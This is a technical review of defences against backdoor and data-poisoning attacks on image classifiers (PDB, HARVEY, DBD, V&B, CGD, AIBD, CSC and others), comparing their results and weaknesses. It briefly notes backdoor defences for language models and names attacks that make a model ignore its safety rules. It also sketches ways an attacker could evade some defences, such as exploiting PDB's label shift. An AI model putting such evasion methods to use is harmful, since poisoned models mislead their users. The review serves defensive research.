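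Against seven attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, PDB averaged 91.36% clean accuracy and 0.71% ASR, compared with 92.89% and 95.03% without a defence. Its ASR was 0.01% on GTSRB and 0.00% on Tiny-ImageNet, where NAB had failed and PDB kept a clean accuracy of 73.03%. Training took about twice as long as usual. When Wei and colleagues used clean images from a generative model instead of real photographs, average accuracy over four attacks fell by only 0.2 points. Zhu and colleagues, who used PDB as a baseline for TR, measured a clean accuracy of 81.70%, almost ten points below Wei and colleagues' result, so PDB's accuracy may depend heavily on the set-up.

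PDB's very low ASRs are weaker evidence than they look, because the label shift can keep a successful attack from being counted. If the attacker's patch overrides the defensive trigger, the network outputs the attacker's target, "aeroplane", for a frog carrying both. Shifting back by one class turns "aeroplane" into "truck", which is wrong but is not the attacker's target, so the error does not raise the ASR.

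One experiment shows that Wei and colleagues measure the ASR after shifting the outputs back. They let the attacker use the same one-class shift as the defender, so both triggers produced the same output, and reported an average ASR of 1.42%. On the raw outputs it would have been around 90%. The trigger-size test also suggests that the measure is too lenient. With the 1×1 trigger, the defensive backdoor failed on about half of the clean images, yet the ASR under BadNets was only 6.88%.

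The network's activations also give evidence that the defensive trigger suppresses the attacker's backdoor. Under BadNets, adding the defensive trigger greatly reduced the change that the attacker's patch causes in them. The share of triggered images that PDB classifies correctly would be a much better test, but it is not among the three metrics that Wei and colleagues use.

An attacker who knew the shift could also exploit it by labelling the poisoned samples "automobile", so that a successful attack produced the final prediction "aeroplane". Wei and colleagues' adaptive attacks, in which the ASR never exceeded 0.82%, varied only the patch size and the poisoning rate. A defender could make exploiting the shift harder by replacing it with a secret random rearrangement of the classes, since any reversible mapping works.

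### Work since 2024

Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, list the need for a large clean dataset among the main limitations of existing defences and propose a method that uses only a tiny one. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, compared 17 defences against 12 attacks but did not include the defensive-trigger methods NAB and PDB.

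*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives some reason to worry about backdoors that stay in a model. It examines CIFAR-10 models after repair with Neural Attention Distillation or another method, BAN, both of which were supposed to remove the backdoor. The original triggers succeeded only 8% to 21% of the time, but alternative triggers, different patterns that activate the same backdoor, succeeded 63% to 87% of the time. NAB and PDB deliberately leave the backdoor in place and train the network to override it only when their own mark is present. NAB learns this override from images with the attacker's original trigger, so its mark might not stop an alternative trigger.

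Other papers apply the defensive trigger to language models, including *P2P* (2025), which adds it to every prompt. Liu and colleagues had also suggested a kind of vaccination, in which the defender carries out an attack, defends against it and hopes that the protection extends to unknown attacks. In a limited test where they knew the target class, a defence built against BadNets also weakened Blend and WaNet somewhat. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) applies a similar idea to generative language models, where the defender plants a backdoor and uses it to remove unknown ones. The defender does not need the attacker's trigger but must know the attack's aim, such as making the model ignore its safety rules.

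## HARVEY and other separate models that sort the data

NAB doesn't change the network or its final training run, but the attacker's backdoor stays in the deployed model. HARVEY, which Zhao and Wressnegger published in 2025, aims to remove the poison before the primary model trains, so that there is no backdoor to override. It uses a second, independent model only to find the poisoned samples. E2ABL's ASR changed by only about a point when a separate model replaced its second head, so the sorting doesn't have to happen inside the primary model.

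### Learning the poison instead of the clean data

Several earlier defences build a model of the clean data and treat a sample as suspect if its label is unlikely under that model. An image of a frog stamped with the trigger patch and labelled "aeroplane" gets a high loss, but so does a clean image of a frog in an unusual pose. To tell the two apart, the model has to learn the ordinary task well from a dataset with untrustworthy labels. A model of the poison only has to learn the link from the patch to "aeroplane". Zhao and Wressnegger argue that this is much easier and therefore separates clean from poisoned samples more accurately.

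The comparison with D-ST supports the argument. D-ST looks for samples whose features are unusually sensitive to image transformations, and its final classifier depends on the samples it judges clean. On CIFAR-10, D-ST's average F1 score for finding poisoned samples was 50% with ResNet-18 but only 14% with the smaller WideResNet-16-1, which has trouble learning ordinary images. HARVEY scored 79% and 80% respectively, so network size barely affected its score.

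### Reverse cross-entropy

HARVEY sorts samples by reverse cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy compares the network's probabilities $p_k$ with the label's distribution $q_k$, which is 1 for the class on file and 0 for the others. It equals $-\sum_k q_k\log p_k$. The reverse version swaps the two distributions. Since $\log 0$ is undefined, it replaces the zeros in $q$ with a small number $\epsilon$, and with $C=-\log\epsilon$ it becomes

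$$\ell_{\text{RCE}}=-\sum_k p_k\log q_k=C\sum_{k\neq y}p_k=C\,(1-p_y),$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the label on file. The loss runs from 0 to $C$, and HARVEY puts its threshold in the middle, at $C/2$. A sample falls below the threshold when $1-p_y<1/2$, so HARVEY suspects a sample if the model of the poison gives its label a probability of more than 50%. The value of $C$ cancels out.

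Zhao and Wressnegger state that they set $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, giving a threshold of about 4.6052. With natural logarithms, the threshold would be 5.76, and 4.6052 corresponds to $\epsilon=10^{-4}$. The slip probably has no consequences. Their loss histograms end at 10, which fits $10^{-4}$, and even using $10^{-5}$ with the printed threshold would only have moved the cut-off from 50% to 60%.

The choice of loss matters less than the paper suggests. Ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, also falls as $p_y$ rises, so for a given model both losses rank the samples in the same order. They differ only in where a convenient threshold lies. When Zhao and Wressnegger replaced reverse cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy, clean accuracy under WaNet fell from 93.56% to 84.07%. But they used a threshold of 5.0, which flags every sample whose label the model gives a probability above 0.7%. A threshold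 of 0.69 would have reproduced the 50% rule. The advantage of reverse cross-entropy is that its fixed range makes the midpoint an obvious threshold. Defenders need a threshold that requires no tuning because they can't see which samples are poisoned.

### Four stages

On the running example, with 5,000 poisoned images among 50,000, HARVEY works as follows:

1. An initial model trains on the whole dataset for 20 epochs. The 25,000 images with the lowest loss become the first suspect set. If all the poisoned images are among them, the poisoning rate in this set is 20%, twice the original rate.
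2. A new reference model trains on the suspect set for ten epochs and then, for one epoch, unlearns those presumed clean images that it classifies correctly. HARVEY measures the loss on all 50,000 images and splits them again at $C/2$. The lower-loss half of the new suspect side becomes the next training set, plus enough other images to keep at least 1% of every class. HARVEY repeats this for 20 rounds.
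3. The reference model as it stood after the first round re-examines the final suspect side. Images to which it assigns a high loss go back to the clean set.
4. The primary model trains from scratch on the clean set for 100 epochs, with ordinary cross-entropy and the usual data augmentation. HARVEY drops everything else.

The second stage is a feedback loop in which a higher poisoning rate makes the reference model learn the backdoor more thoroughly, which improves the next split and raises the poisoning rate again. The split settles after about ten rounds. HARVEY trains the reference model with ABL's local gradient ascent but lowers the threshold $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.01, so the model can reach about 99% confidence in a label before training pushes that confidence back down.

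By the last round, the reference model has learned little besides the backdoor. It gives the label "aeroplane" a high probability on both stamped frogs and most real aeroplanes, so HARVEY treats both as suspect. If HARVEY dropped all the suspect images, the primary model would have almost no aeroplanes to learn from and could lose up to ten points of clean accuracy.

The third stage, which Zhao and Wressnegger call meta-splitting, recovers these images. The first-round model has also learned the backdoor, but it retains some of the ordinary task and separates real aeroplanes from stamped frogs. HARVEY drops an image only if both versions of the reference model give its label a low loss. When Zhao and Wressnegger used the ninth-round model for this check, clean accuracy fell because that model already gave real aeroplanes a low loss. The choice of round did not affect how much poison HARVEY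 removed.

### Results

Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY against BadNets, Trojan, Blend, CL, Dynamic and WaNet. The poisoning rate was 10%, except for CL, where they poisoned half of the target class, or all of it on Tiny-ImageNet. They compared it with ABL, DBD, D-ST and CBD, none of which needs a clean reference set. The table gives averages over the six attacks. (They come from the individual scores, because some of the printed averages don't match their own rows.)

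| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, HARVEY | ASR, HARVEY | Highest ASR, HARVEY | ASR, best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1 | 89.83% | 88.91% | 1.19% | 1.83% | 5.54% (ABL) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.77% | 93.48% | 0.76% | 1.22% | 11.86% (ABL) |
| GTSRB, WideResNet-16-1 | 96.65% | 96.77% | 0.18% | 0.87% | 7.81% (ABL) |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 97.25% | 96.57% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 18.38% (D-ST) |
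| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 56.98% | 57.08% | 0.11% | 0.48% | 3.29% (CBD) |

On CIFAR-10, HARVEY's ASR is about what ordinary errors alone would produce (roughly 0.7% with ResNet-18). In plots of the final model's features, poisoned images also appear with their original classes, but Zhao and Wressnegger don't report how many triggered images the model classifies correctly.

HARVEY catches nearly all the poison but also discards some clean data. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it found every poisoned sample under BadNets, Blend and Dynamic, and missed about 73 of 5,000 under WaNet. The reported precision implies that it also discarded between 1,600 and 4,000 clean images, depending on the attack, which is a small loss out of about 45,000.

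The paper's claim that ASR stays below 2% in the worst case holds in its main comparison but not in its appendix. There, WaNet's ASR on VGG11, an older type of network, was 2.15%, and clean accuracy fell from 88.95% to 86.42%. On MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, ASR never exceeded 1.14%.

When the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 10% to 20%, ASR remained low (at most 1.64% at the higher rate), but clean accuracy fell by about four points for Blend and WaNet, to just under 90%. On unpoisoned data, the method lowered accuracy by between 0.08 points (CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18) and 1.3 points (GTSRB with WideResNet-16-1).

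### What HARVEY depends on

Without the unlearning step in stage two, the reference model kept too much ordinary knowledge and split the data badly. Under WaNet, clean accuracy fell to 80.89% and ASR rose to 8.14%, and the results for Dynamic were similar.

HARVEY is sensitive to two settings, the threshold $\gamma$ and the weight of the unlearning loss, which are both 0.01 by default. When Zhao and Wressnegger raised $\gamma$ to 0.02, the reference model learned the Dynamic and WaNet triggers less well, and the unlearning step then put some of their poisoned samples on the clean side of the split. Raising the unlearning weight to 0.015 or more either lowered clean accuracy or spoiled the split. However, the paper gives only one pair of values for three datasets and several networks, so a defender may never need to change them.

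They also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker fills part of the dataset with copies of a single clean aeroplane image, hoping that HARVEY will isolate this easily learned cluster instead of the poison. The highest ASR was 2.57%, for WaNet, and no other attack passed 1.12%. Clean accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%, partly because the copies had replaced useful images. The adaptive attack is not well aimed, because HARVEY has no fixed quota of suspects and can throw out the copies and the poison together. A trigger that the network learns slowly would be a harder test, as it would for E2ABL, but the paper doesn't include one.

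HARVEY's scores also come only from its own authors, and the large comparison in which TR did best did not include HARVEY. In a related paper, *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger observe that recent triggers blend into ordinary features, making poisoned samples harder to separate, but argue that a defence doesn't always need a strict separation.

### DBD: removing labels instead of images

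A defender who distrusts a sample can also keep the image and drop only its label. In a dirty-label attack, the false label causes the harm, and a picture of a frog with a trigger stamped on it is still usable as a picture of a frog. Semi-supervised learning trains on these unlabelled images together with labelled ones, using the network's own predictions in place of the missing labels.

The method called DBD, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, proposed, works this way. It has no separate sorting model. Instead, the primary model does the sorting itself at an early point in its training, before it can pick up the backdoor:

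1. The network learns features without labels, like the one behind NAB's second labeller, in this case by learning to recognise altered copies of the same picture. Stamped frogs end up close to other frogs, partly because the heavy alterations damage the patch.
2. With these features frozen, the final layers train on all the labels. A stamped frog labelled "aeroplane" now has a high loss, the opposite of what happens in ABL and HARVEY. The half of the data with the lowest loss counts as credible.
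3. The whole network trains again. The credible half keeps its labels, and the other half loses them.

In the running example, this removes 25,000 labels, of which at least 20,000 are correct. DBD can tolerate this loss because it keeps the images. When Huang and colleagues retrained only the final layers on the credible half, clean accuracy was 77% to 79%. With the full third step it was 91% to 92%, although part of that gain comes from training the whole network again. Across BadNets, Blend, WaNet and CL on CIFAR-10, at poisoning rates of 2.5% to 5%, DBD's ASR was at most 1.73%. Huang and colleagues also tested a trigger that covered the whole image and was optimised on the attacker's own label-free network to pull poisoned images into a separate cluster. Its ASR was 99.70% without a defence but 1.02% against DBD, probably because the trigger did not transfer to a newly trained network,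 as in TR's tests.

Other researchers have had mixed results with DBD. For Blend on CIFAR-10, reruns have produced ASRs of 3.78%, 99.91% and 100%. DBD is more clearly weak against clean-label attacks, because a stamped aeroplane labelled "aeroplane" sits among the other aeroplanes and has a plausible label, so its loss doesn't mark it as poisoned. In HARVEY's comparison, DBD removed the labels of only 50% of the samples poisoned by CL, no better than picking half the dataset at random, and the ASR was 100%.

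On Tiny-ImageNet, the split was backwards. Under BadNets, it put more than 99% of the poisoned samples in the credible half, which doubled that half's poisoning rate to about 20%. With 200 classes, the label-free features were probably too weak for the final layers to learn most ordinary images, so the samples with a patch were again the easiest to fit. All six attacks had an ASR of 100% against DBD. Zhao and Wressnegger see this difficulty in any model of the clean data, because it has to be good at the ordinary task before it can find the poison.

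### The Victim and the Beneficiary

*The Victim and The Beneficiary* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces V&B, which trains one network to recognise poisoned samples, as HARVEY does, but removes only the labels of suspected samples and keeps the samples, as DBD does.

The first network, the Victim, trains on the whole dataset for one epoch. V&B then computes the entropy of the Victim's prediction for each image and scales the values to between 0 and 1. Images with entropy below a threshold, on which the Victim is already confident, become suspects, and from then on the Victim trains only on suspects. On CIFAR-10, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.2 over three epochs. This test for suspects does not use the dataset's labels.

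The second network, the Beneficiary, is the primary model. It trains on the credible images for 100 epochs, using an augmentation that finds the region to which the network responds most strongly and blends it with the same region of another image. If a poisoned sample has slipped through, that region is likely to contain the trigger. For another 100 epochs the suspects return without their labels. The Beneficiary supplies a pseudo-label $\hat y$, and V&B subtracts the Victim's prediction $F_v(x)$ from it:

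$$y'=\operatorname{clip}\big(\hat y-F_v(x),\,0,\,1\big).$$

Suppose the Victim gives a stamped frog a probability of 0.95 for "aeroplane" and 0.02 for "frog". If the Beneficiary predicts "frog", that label keeps a weight of 0.98. If the Beneficiary has partly learned the backdoor and predicts "aeroplane", the weight drops to 0.05, and the image has almost no influence on training. The Victim therefore has to predict the backdoor label confidently on poisoned images while misclassifying most clean ones. If it also classified ordinary frogs correctly, the subtraction would wipe out their correct labels.

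With V&B, ASR was at most 1.13% against six attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, and clean accuracy was about 94%. When Zhu and colleagues used only its filter and dropped the suspected samples, ASR was still 76.70% for Blend, 90.97% for WaNet and 93.04% for Dynamic. The table shows how the other parts of V&B make up for the poisoned samples that the filter misses.

| Parts in use | Blend | WaNet | Dynamic |
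|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 76.70% | 90.97% | 93.04% |
| + blending augmentation | 1.42% | 25.16% | 50.01% |
| + suspects without labels | 1.52% | 1.23% | 28.79% |
| + subtraction for suspects | 0.73% | 0.61% | 1.43% |
| + subtraction for all images | 0.63% | 0.54% | 1.13% |

HARVEY misses so few poisoned samples that it can remove the samples it flags and train the primary model normally on the rest. V&B's filter misses many more, so V&B also has to change how the primary model is trained.

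### An outside model as judge

Each of these sorting models learns from the poisoned dataset itself. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses CLIP, a public model already trained on hundreds of millions of images with captions. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with the names of the classes. It may not be very accurate on the defender's task, but it hasn't learned from the poisoned dataset to label a frog stamped with the trigger as an aeroplane.

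The defender first trains the primary model on the suspect dataset in the ordinary way, backdoor included. The method, CGD, then ranks every image twice, by CLIP's loss on the label and by the primary model's own loss after five epochs. It treats an image as poisoned if it is among the 10% with the highest CLIP loss or the 10% with the lowest loss in the primary model. Images outside the top and bottom 20% respectively count as clean. (The paper gives the two percentages in both orders, but only this one leaves the mixed group in between that it describes.)

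The two tests cover different attacks, as these ASRs on CIFAR-10 show:

| Test used to split the data | Clean-label attacks | Clean-image attacks | Average, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 46.4% | 3.6% | 13.8% |
| Primary model only | 1.3% | 38.7% | 25.1% |
| Both | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

If an aeroplane image is stamped with a trigger but still labelled "aeroplane", CLIP finds no mismatch between image and label, but the primary model learns the sample suspiciously fast, so its low loss can expose it. In a clean-image attack, the attacker changes only the labels. CLIP can detect that these labels are wrong, but a test based on low loss misses many of the samples because they are not especially easy to learn. With ABL as the defence, the two attacks of this kind had success rates of 99.6% and 100%. HARVEY's experiments include no clean-image attack.

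CGD repairs the backdoored model instead of training a new one on the clean part. It trains the model on the clean images, unlearns the labels of the poisoned ones and pulls the model's predictions on them towards CLIP's. All three parts are necessary. Without CLIP's guidance, the average ASR was 53.5% with the same split. The full method averaged 0.2% over eleven attacks in the main CIFAR-10 comparison, with a clean accuracy of 93.2%.

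CLIP could contain a backdoor too. Xu and colleagues planted one, in the hardest case with the same trigger and target as the attack on the dataset, and the attack success rate stayed at or below 0.6%. But they tested only the BadNets patch, which can be detected from the primary model's loss alone. CLIP's weights are also public, so an attacker could perturb frog images until CLIP classifies them as aeroplanes. The paper's adaptive attacks weaken a clean-label trigger or mix features of two classes under the label of a third, but none of them perturbs images against CLIP in this way.

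### When the outside model knows the task poorly

Xu and colleagues tested CGD on 17 datasets against three attacks. It failed completely once, against BPP on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. CLIP's accuracy there was 13.4%, barely better than guessing among ten digits, and the ASR was 100%. On the same data, Blend and the clean-label attack CTRL reached ASRs of only 0.1% and 8.6%, because the primary model's loss still exposed them. A poor outside model therefore does the most harm when the loss test also misses the attack.

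Better versions of CLIP fixed the failure. The table gives the results for BPP on SVHN and on PCAM, a two-class medical dataset.

| Dataset | Version of CLIP | CLIP's accuracy | ASR after CGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Original | 13.4% | 100% |
| SVHN | LAION-400M | 27.7% | 15.2% |
| SVHN | LAION-2B | 38.8% | 2.6% |
| PCAM | Original | 52.3% | 69.5% |
| PCAM | BioMed | 60.1% | 15.8% |
| PCAM | PubMed | 62.7% | 6.1% |

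CGD works even when CLIP's accuracy is low, but the accuracy has to be clearly above chance. Xu and colleagues added noise to CLIP's outputs until it classified only 7.5% of Tiny-ImageNet correctly, and ASR still stayed at or below 5%. With 200 classes, 7.5% is fifteen times the rate of random guessing. CGD only needs CLIP to rate false labels as less plausible than true ones, and a model that confuses similar animals can still do that for a frog labelled "aeroplane".

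A defender can estimate CLIP's accuracy on a dataset before relying on CGD. Most labels in a poisoned dataset are correct, so the rate at which CLIP agrees with them is a fair estimate. If that rate is close to chance, the defender should look for a version of CLIP trained on similar images. DBD's backwards split on Tiny-ImageNet was harder to notice because the finished model still classified about 51% of clean images correctly, only six percentage points below an undefended model.

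## Which label to give a poisoned sample

HARVEY drops the images it suspects, while DBD and V&B keep them without their labels. E2ABL and NAB replace the labels, E2ABL using its main head and NAB using either of its two labellers. A true label makes the image usable for training and weakens any poison that the defender has missed.

### Why relabelling can do more than deletion

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, by adding a small patch. They then removed a random share of the poisoned images, as if a defender had found only those, and retrained the network from scratch. Accuracy on triggered images did not improve until the share removed reached about 80%, so roughly 100 missed images were enough to keep the backdoor working.

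Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning*, measured how much relabelling adds to filtering. They planted 1,000 BadNets samples in CIFAR-10 and learned features from the images without using the labels. Their filter rejects an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. It missed only 32 of the poisoned images, but a network trained on the accepted images still had an attack success rate of 68.9%. When they also returned some rejected images to the training set with their neighbours' most common label, the rate fell to 4.2%, although the same 32 poisoned images were still there.

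After deletion, the 32 remaining stamped images are all labelled "aeroplane", so the patch predicts that label perfectly. If the defender instead returns 288 stamped images under their true labels, only 32 of 320, or 10%, are labelled "aeroplane". This is the same share as in the whole dataset, so the patch no longer helps predict whether an image is labelled "aeroplane".

Wang and colleagues also use a linear classifier to show how strong the link to the target has to be. Let $m$ be the amount by which a picture's ordinary features favour "frog" over "aeroplane", and $p$ the amount by which the patch favours "aeroplane". If the classifier must get every training image right by a margin of at least $\tau$, then

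$$m\ge\tau\quad\text{(clean frog)},\qquad p-m\ge\tau\quad\text{(stamped frog labelled "aeroplane")}.$$

Adding the two conditions gives $p\ge 2\tau$, so the patch must contribute at least twice the required margin. A stamped frog relabelled "frog" adds the condition $m-p\ge\tau$. For frogs with the same ordinary features, this contradicts the second condition, so the classifier has to get one group wrong, and getting the smaller group wrong gives a lower training loss.

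Relabelling therefore works only if the relabelled images sufficiently outnumber the missed ones. In Li and colleagues' test, relabelling 1% of the data fell far short of this and left the ASR at 100%. When Wang and colleagues relabelled images without discarding the other rejected ones, the ASR was 79.8%.

The idea goes back at least to Neural Cleanse, a 2019 defence that reconstructs the trigger. Neural Cleanse then adds the trigger to clean images and trains the model on them with their correct labels, according to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). A defender who starts from the attacker's images doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger, but has to find a new label for each image.

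### One label for all the poison

In *Poison as a Cure*, Chan and Ong (2019) assumed that all the poisoned images came from a single class, the base class. The defender then needs to identify only two classes, the target and the base.

One method examines input gradients, which show how changing each pixel would affect the loss. The gradients of poisoned images in the target class share a component that resembles the trigger. Images in that class therefore fall into two groups according to how strongly this component appears, whereas images in an unpoisoned class form one group.

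To find the base class, the method recomputes the gradients with each of the other classes as the label. For example, if the attacker added the patch only to pictures of frogs, changing the patch is enough to switch the network's output from "aeroplane" to "frog", so the gradient for the label "frog" concentrates on the patch. Switching the output to "cat" would require changing the animal too, so the gradient for that label spreads over the picture.

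Chan and Ong relabel every suspected image as the base class. They also add the recovered trigger to images from other classes without changing their labels, then retrain the poisoned model for one epoch. They tested nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, once with a faint overlay as the trigger and once with a single altered pixel, and identified both classes correctly in all 18 experiments. Accuracy on triggered base-class images rose from at most 16.6% to between 81% and 98%, while clean accuracy fell by no more than one point.

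The results are strong on a measure that many later papers leave out, but the assumption is restrictive. In the running example, the stamped images come from nine classes, so giving them all the same label would be right for about one in nine.

### Labels from a model trained on clean samples

*Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents MeCa, which predicts a label for each suspected image with a model trained on the remaining images. To find the suspected images, MeCa replaces a random patch of each image with adversarial noise and measures how much a backdoored model's prediction changes. Predictions on poisoned images mostly stay the same because the trigger dominates them. Pu and colleagues derive this robustness for a simplified kernel model, but only as the number of poisoned samples approaches the number of clean ones, a much higher proportion than the 5% in most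 of their experiments.

In each round, the backdoored model unlearns the images whose predictions changed most and trains on the others. Like HARVEY's reference model, it ends up encoding little besides the backdoor, so the images it misclassifies are treated as clean. A new model trains on these images, labels the rest and then fine-tunes on the combined set.

Pu and colleagues report their main results without relabelling. Adding it raised average clean accuracy across eight attacks on CIFAR-10 from 84.29% to 86.65% and lowered the ASR from 0.33% to 0.03%. Detection had already worked so well that the new labels mainly gave the model more data.

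### Labels from an adversarial attack

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, get the labels from the backdoored model. They apply projected gradient descent, an adversarial attack that changes the pixels in small steps to raise the loss, until the model's prediction changes. The new prediction is the adversarial label.

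A clean image usually changes class after a few steps of adversarial perturbation. A frog image stamped with the trigger patch takes more steps, because the model strongly associates the patch with "aeroplane". Yin and colleagues suggest that once the perturbation counteracts the patch, the image no longer activates the backdoor neurons, and the model responds to the picture itself. The model has learned what frogs look like from thousands of clean examples, so it is likely to predict "frog". On CIFAR-10, the adversarial label matched the true class for at least 40% of poisoned images, compared with 11% for a random choice among the other nine classes.

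The AIBD defence uses the number of steps to detect poison and the adversarial label to correct it. After an adjustment that widens the gap between clean and poisoned images, it ranks them by step count and relabels the top 20%. It then retrains the network and reduces the relabelled share by two percentage points at a time until clean accuracy comes close to that of the backdoored model. The stopping rule needs only clean accuracy, which a defender can measure. In the experiments, accuracy levelled off when the relabelled share was about equal to the true poisoning rate.

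With ResNet-18, a 10% poisoning rate and six attacks, AIBD reduced the average ASR on CIFAR-10 from 99.73% to 0.33%. Yin and colleagues also kept AIBD's detection step and changed only the treatment of the suspects:

| Treatment of suspects | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 78.52% | 2.77% |
| Random labels | 83.24% | 1.26% |
| Adversarial labels | 84.99% | 0.33% |

Random labels remove nearly all of the backdoor, as Liu and colleagues also found for NAB. The better labels add 1.75 points of clean accuracy and lower the ASR by about one point. The gain is modest, but AIBD needs no extra computation to get these labels, because its detection step has already run the attack on every image.

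### CSC and the virtual class

Cluster Segregation Concealment (*CSC*; Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) moves every suspected image into an extra "virtual" class instead of guessing its true label. For CIFAR-10, this is an eleventh class reserved for poisoned images.

CSC first trains the whole network normally for 100 epochs on the poisoned data. After each of the first ten epochs, it looks for poison:

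1. It takes each image's features from the second-to-last layer and uses t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together, to reduce them to a few dimensions.
2. It groups the points with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm. DBSCAN starts a cluster wherever a point has enough neighbours within a set radius (here 3) and extends it through adjoining dense regions. The defender doesn't have to choose the number of clusters.
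3. It adds the images in every anomalous cluster to a list of suspects, which accumulates over the ten epochs because any single epoch is unreliable.

The paper gives two versions of the test for an anomalous cluster. In one, a cluster is anomalous if it is not the largest and its images carry either a single label or all the labels in the dataset. Stamped images that are all labelled "aeroplane" meet the single-label condition, and the all-labels condition would catch an attack with many target labels. In the other version, every cluster except the largest is anomalous.

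Both versions should fail once the network can tell ordinary classes apart. Cars and horses would then form separate clusters, each with a single label, and CSC would flag all but the largest. The test makes sense only while the clean images form one large cluster. Shi and colleagues say that clean images gather in dominant clusters early in training, but ten epochs is a long time for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and they don't explain why the classes haven't separated by then.

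CSC nevertheless detected poisoned samples very well in tests of ten attacks on CIFAR-10. Between 98.2% and 100% of the samples it flagged were poisoned. It found at least 94% of the poisoned samples for every attack except Adap-Blend, which is designed to keep them from standing out, where it found 84.6%. An attack that the network learns slowly could be even harder to detect, as with E2ABL and HARVEY. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) showed that advanced methods for cleaning datasets wrongly assume backdoors are always simpler to learn than ordinary features.

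### Replacing the link to the target

After training, CSC freezes everything except the final layer, which now has an output for the virtual class. It retrains this layer for ten epochs with ordinary cross-entropy, using the original labels for the presumed clean images and the virtual label for the suspects. The frozen layers still respond to the patch, but the final layer learns to connect that response to the virtual class instead of "aeroplane".

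This can work even when CSC misses hundreds of poisoned images. By the end of training, the frozen layers probably produce similar features for almost all stamped images, including those that did not cluster early on. Suppose the features are identical, and 95% of these images carry the virtual label while 5% are still labelled "aeroplane". Cross-entropy is lowest when the final layer assigns a probability of 0.95 to the virtual class and 0.05 to "aeroplane", so the model classifies every stamped image as virtual. In this idealised case, CSC would need to find only just over half of the poisoned images.

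Shi and colleagues compared CSC with nine other defences on four datasets. They count twelve attacks, although their results cover eleven. The table gives averages for ResNet-18 over the attacks on each dataset. (The accuracies come from the individual scores, because the printed averages also include training on unpoisoned data.)

| Dataset | Attacks | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, CSC | ASR, no defence | ASR, CSC | Lowest ASR among rivals |
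|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.63% | 94.24% | 96.55% | 0.02% | 14.46% (Neural Attention Distillation) |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 74.26% | 73.67% | 98.13% | 0.01% | 0.00% (ABL) |
| GTSRB | 8 | 97.11% | 96.51% | 98.67% | 0.19% | 2.56% (CBD) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5 | 87.07% | 86.56% | 96.88% | 0.06% | 1.60% (ASD) |

CSC's highest ASR in any of these tests was 0.37%. ABL's ASR was as low on CIFAR-100, but its clean accuracy was seven points lower than CSC's. In a test with four attacks on CIFAR-10, CSC also kept the average ASR at or below 0.013% at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. Training took 35 minutes with CSC, compared with 29 without a defence.

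The margin over the other defences is less certain. Shi and colleagues report an ASR of 75.45% for ABL against BadNets on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.04% in the original ABL paper. They describe BadNets as a "multi-target" attack, so they may have used a version with several target labels, which ABL is not designed for. Their comparison also leaves out TR, V&B and HARVEY.

A separate test compared treatments for the suspects that CSC had found. Over four attacks, average clean accuracy was 74.74% with unlearning and 95.03% with the virtual class. Both had an ASR of almost zero. The test did not include relabelling the suspects with predicted or random classes, so it doesn't show whether the virtual class is better than an ordinary new label.

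### A flag instead of an answer

A low ASR means something different for CSC because most triggered images should come out as "virtual". The ASR counts this as a success for the defender, although the model has not classified the image. If a self-driving car's camera captured a stop sign with the attacker's sticker on it, the "virtual" label would indicate that something is wrong with the image, but not that the car should stop. Shi and colleagues do not report how often triggered images are labelled "virtual" and how often they are given some other wrong label.

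The deployed model also has eleven outputs instead of ten for CIFAR-10, and any software that uses it must handle the extra class. Deleting the eleventh output after training would restore the original format but might bring back the backdoor, because any missed poisoned samples are still labelled "aeroplane", which makes that class a likely second choice for stamped images.

### When the given label is already true

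Abbasi and colleagues note that clean-label poison gets past simple label checks. A defender who finds it by other means gains nothing by restoring the true label, because the sample already has that label and would return to the training set exactly as the attacker made it. The table compares the expected result of using each source of labels for clean-label poison and for suspected samples that are clean.

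| Source of the new label | Stamped frog labelled "aeroplane" | Stamped aeroplane, correctly labelled | Clean image suspected by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base class (Chan and Ong) | "Frog", if all the poison came from frogs | No separate base class to find | The base class, which is wrong |
| Label-free neighbours (Wang and colleagues) | Usually "frog" | Usually accepted unchanged | Usually wrong, if relabelled |
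| Model trained on clean samples (MeCa) | Usually "frog" | Usually "aeroplane" | Usually its own label |
| Adversarial attack (AIBD) | "Frog" in at least 40% of cases | Another class | Another class |
| Virtual class (CSC) | "Virtual" | "Virtual" | "Virtual" |

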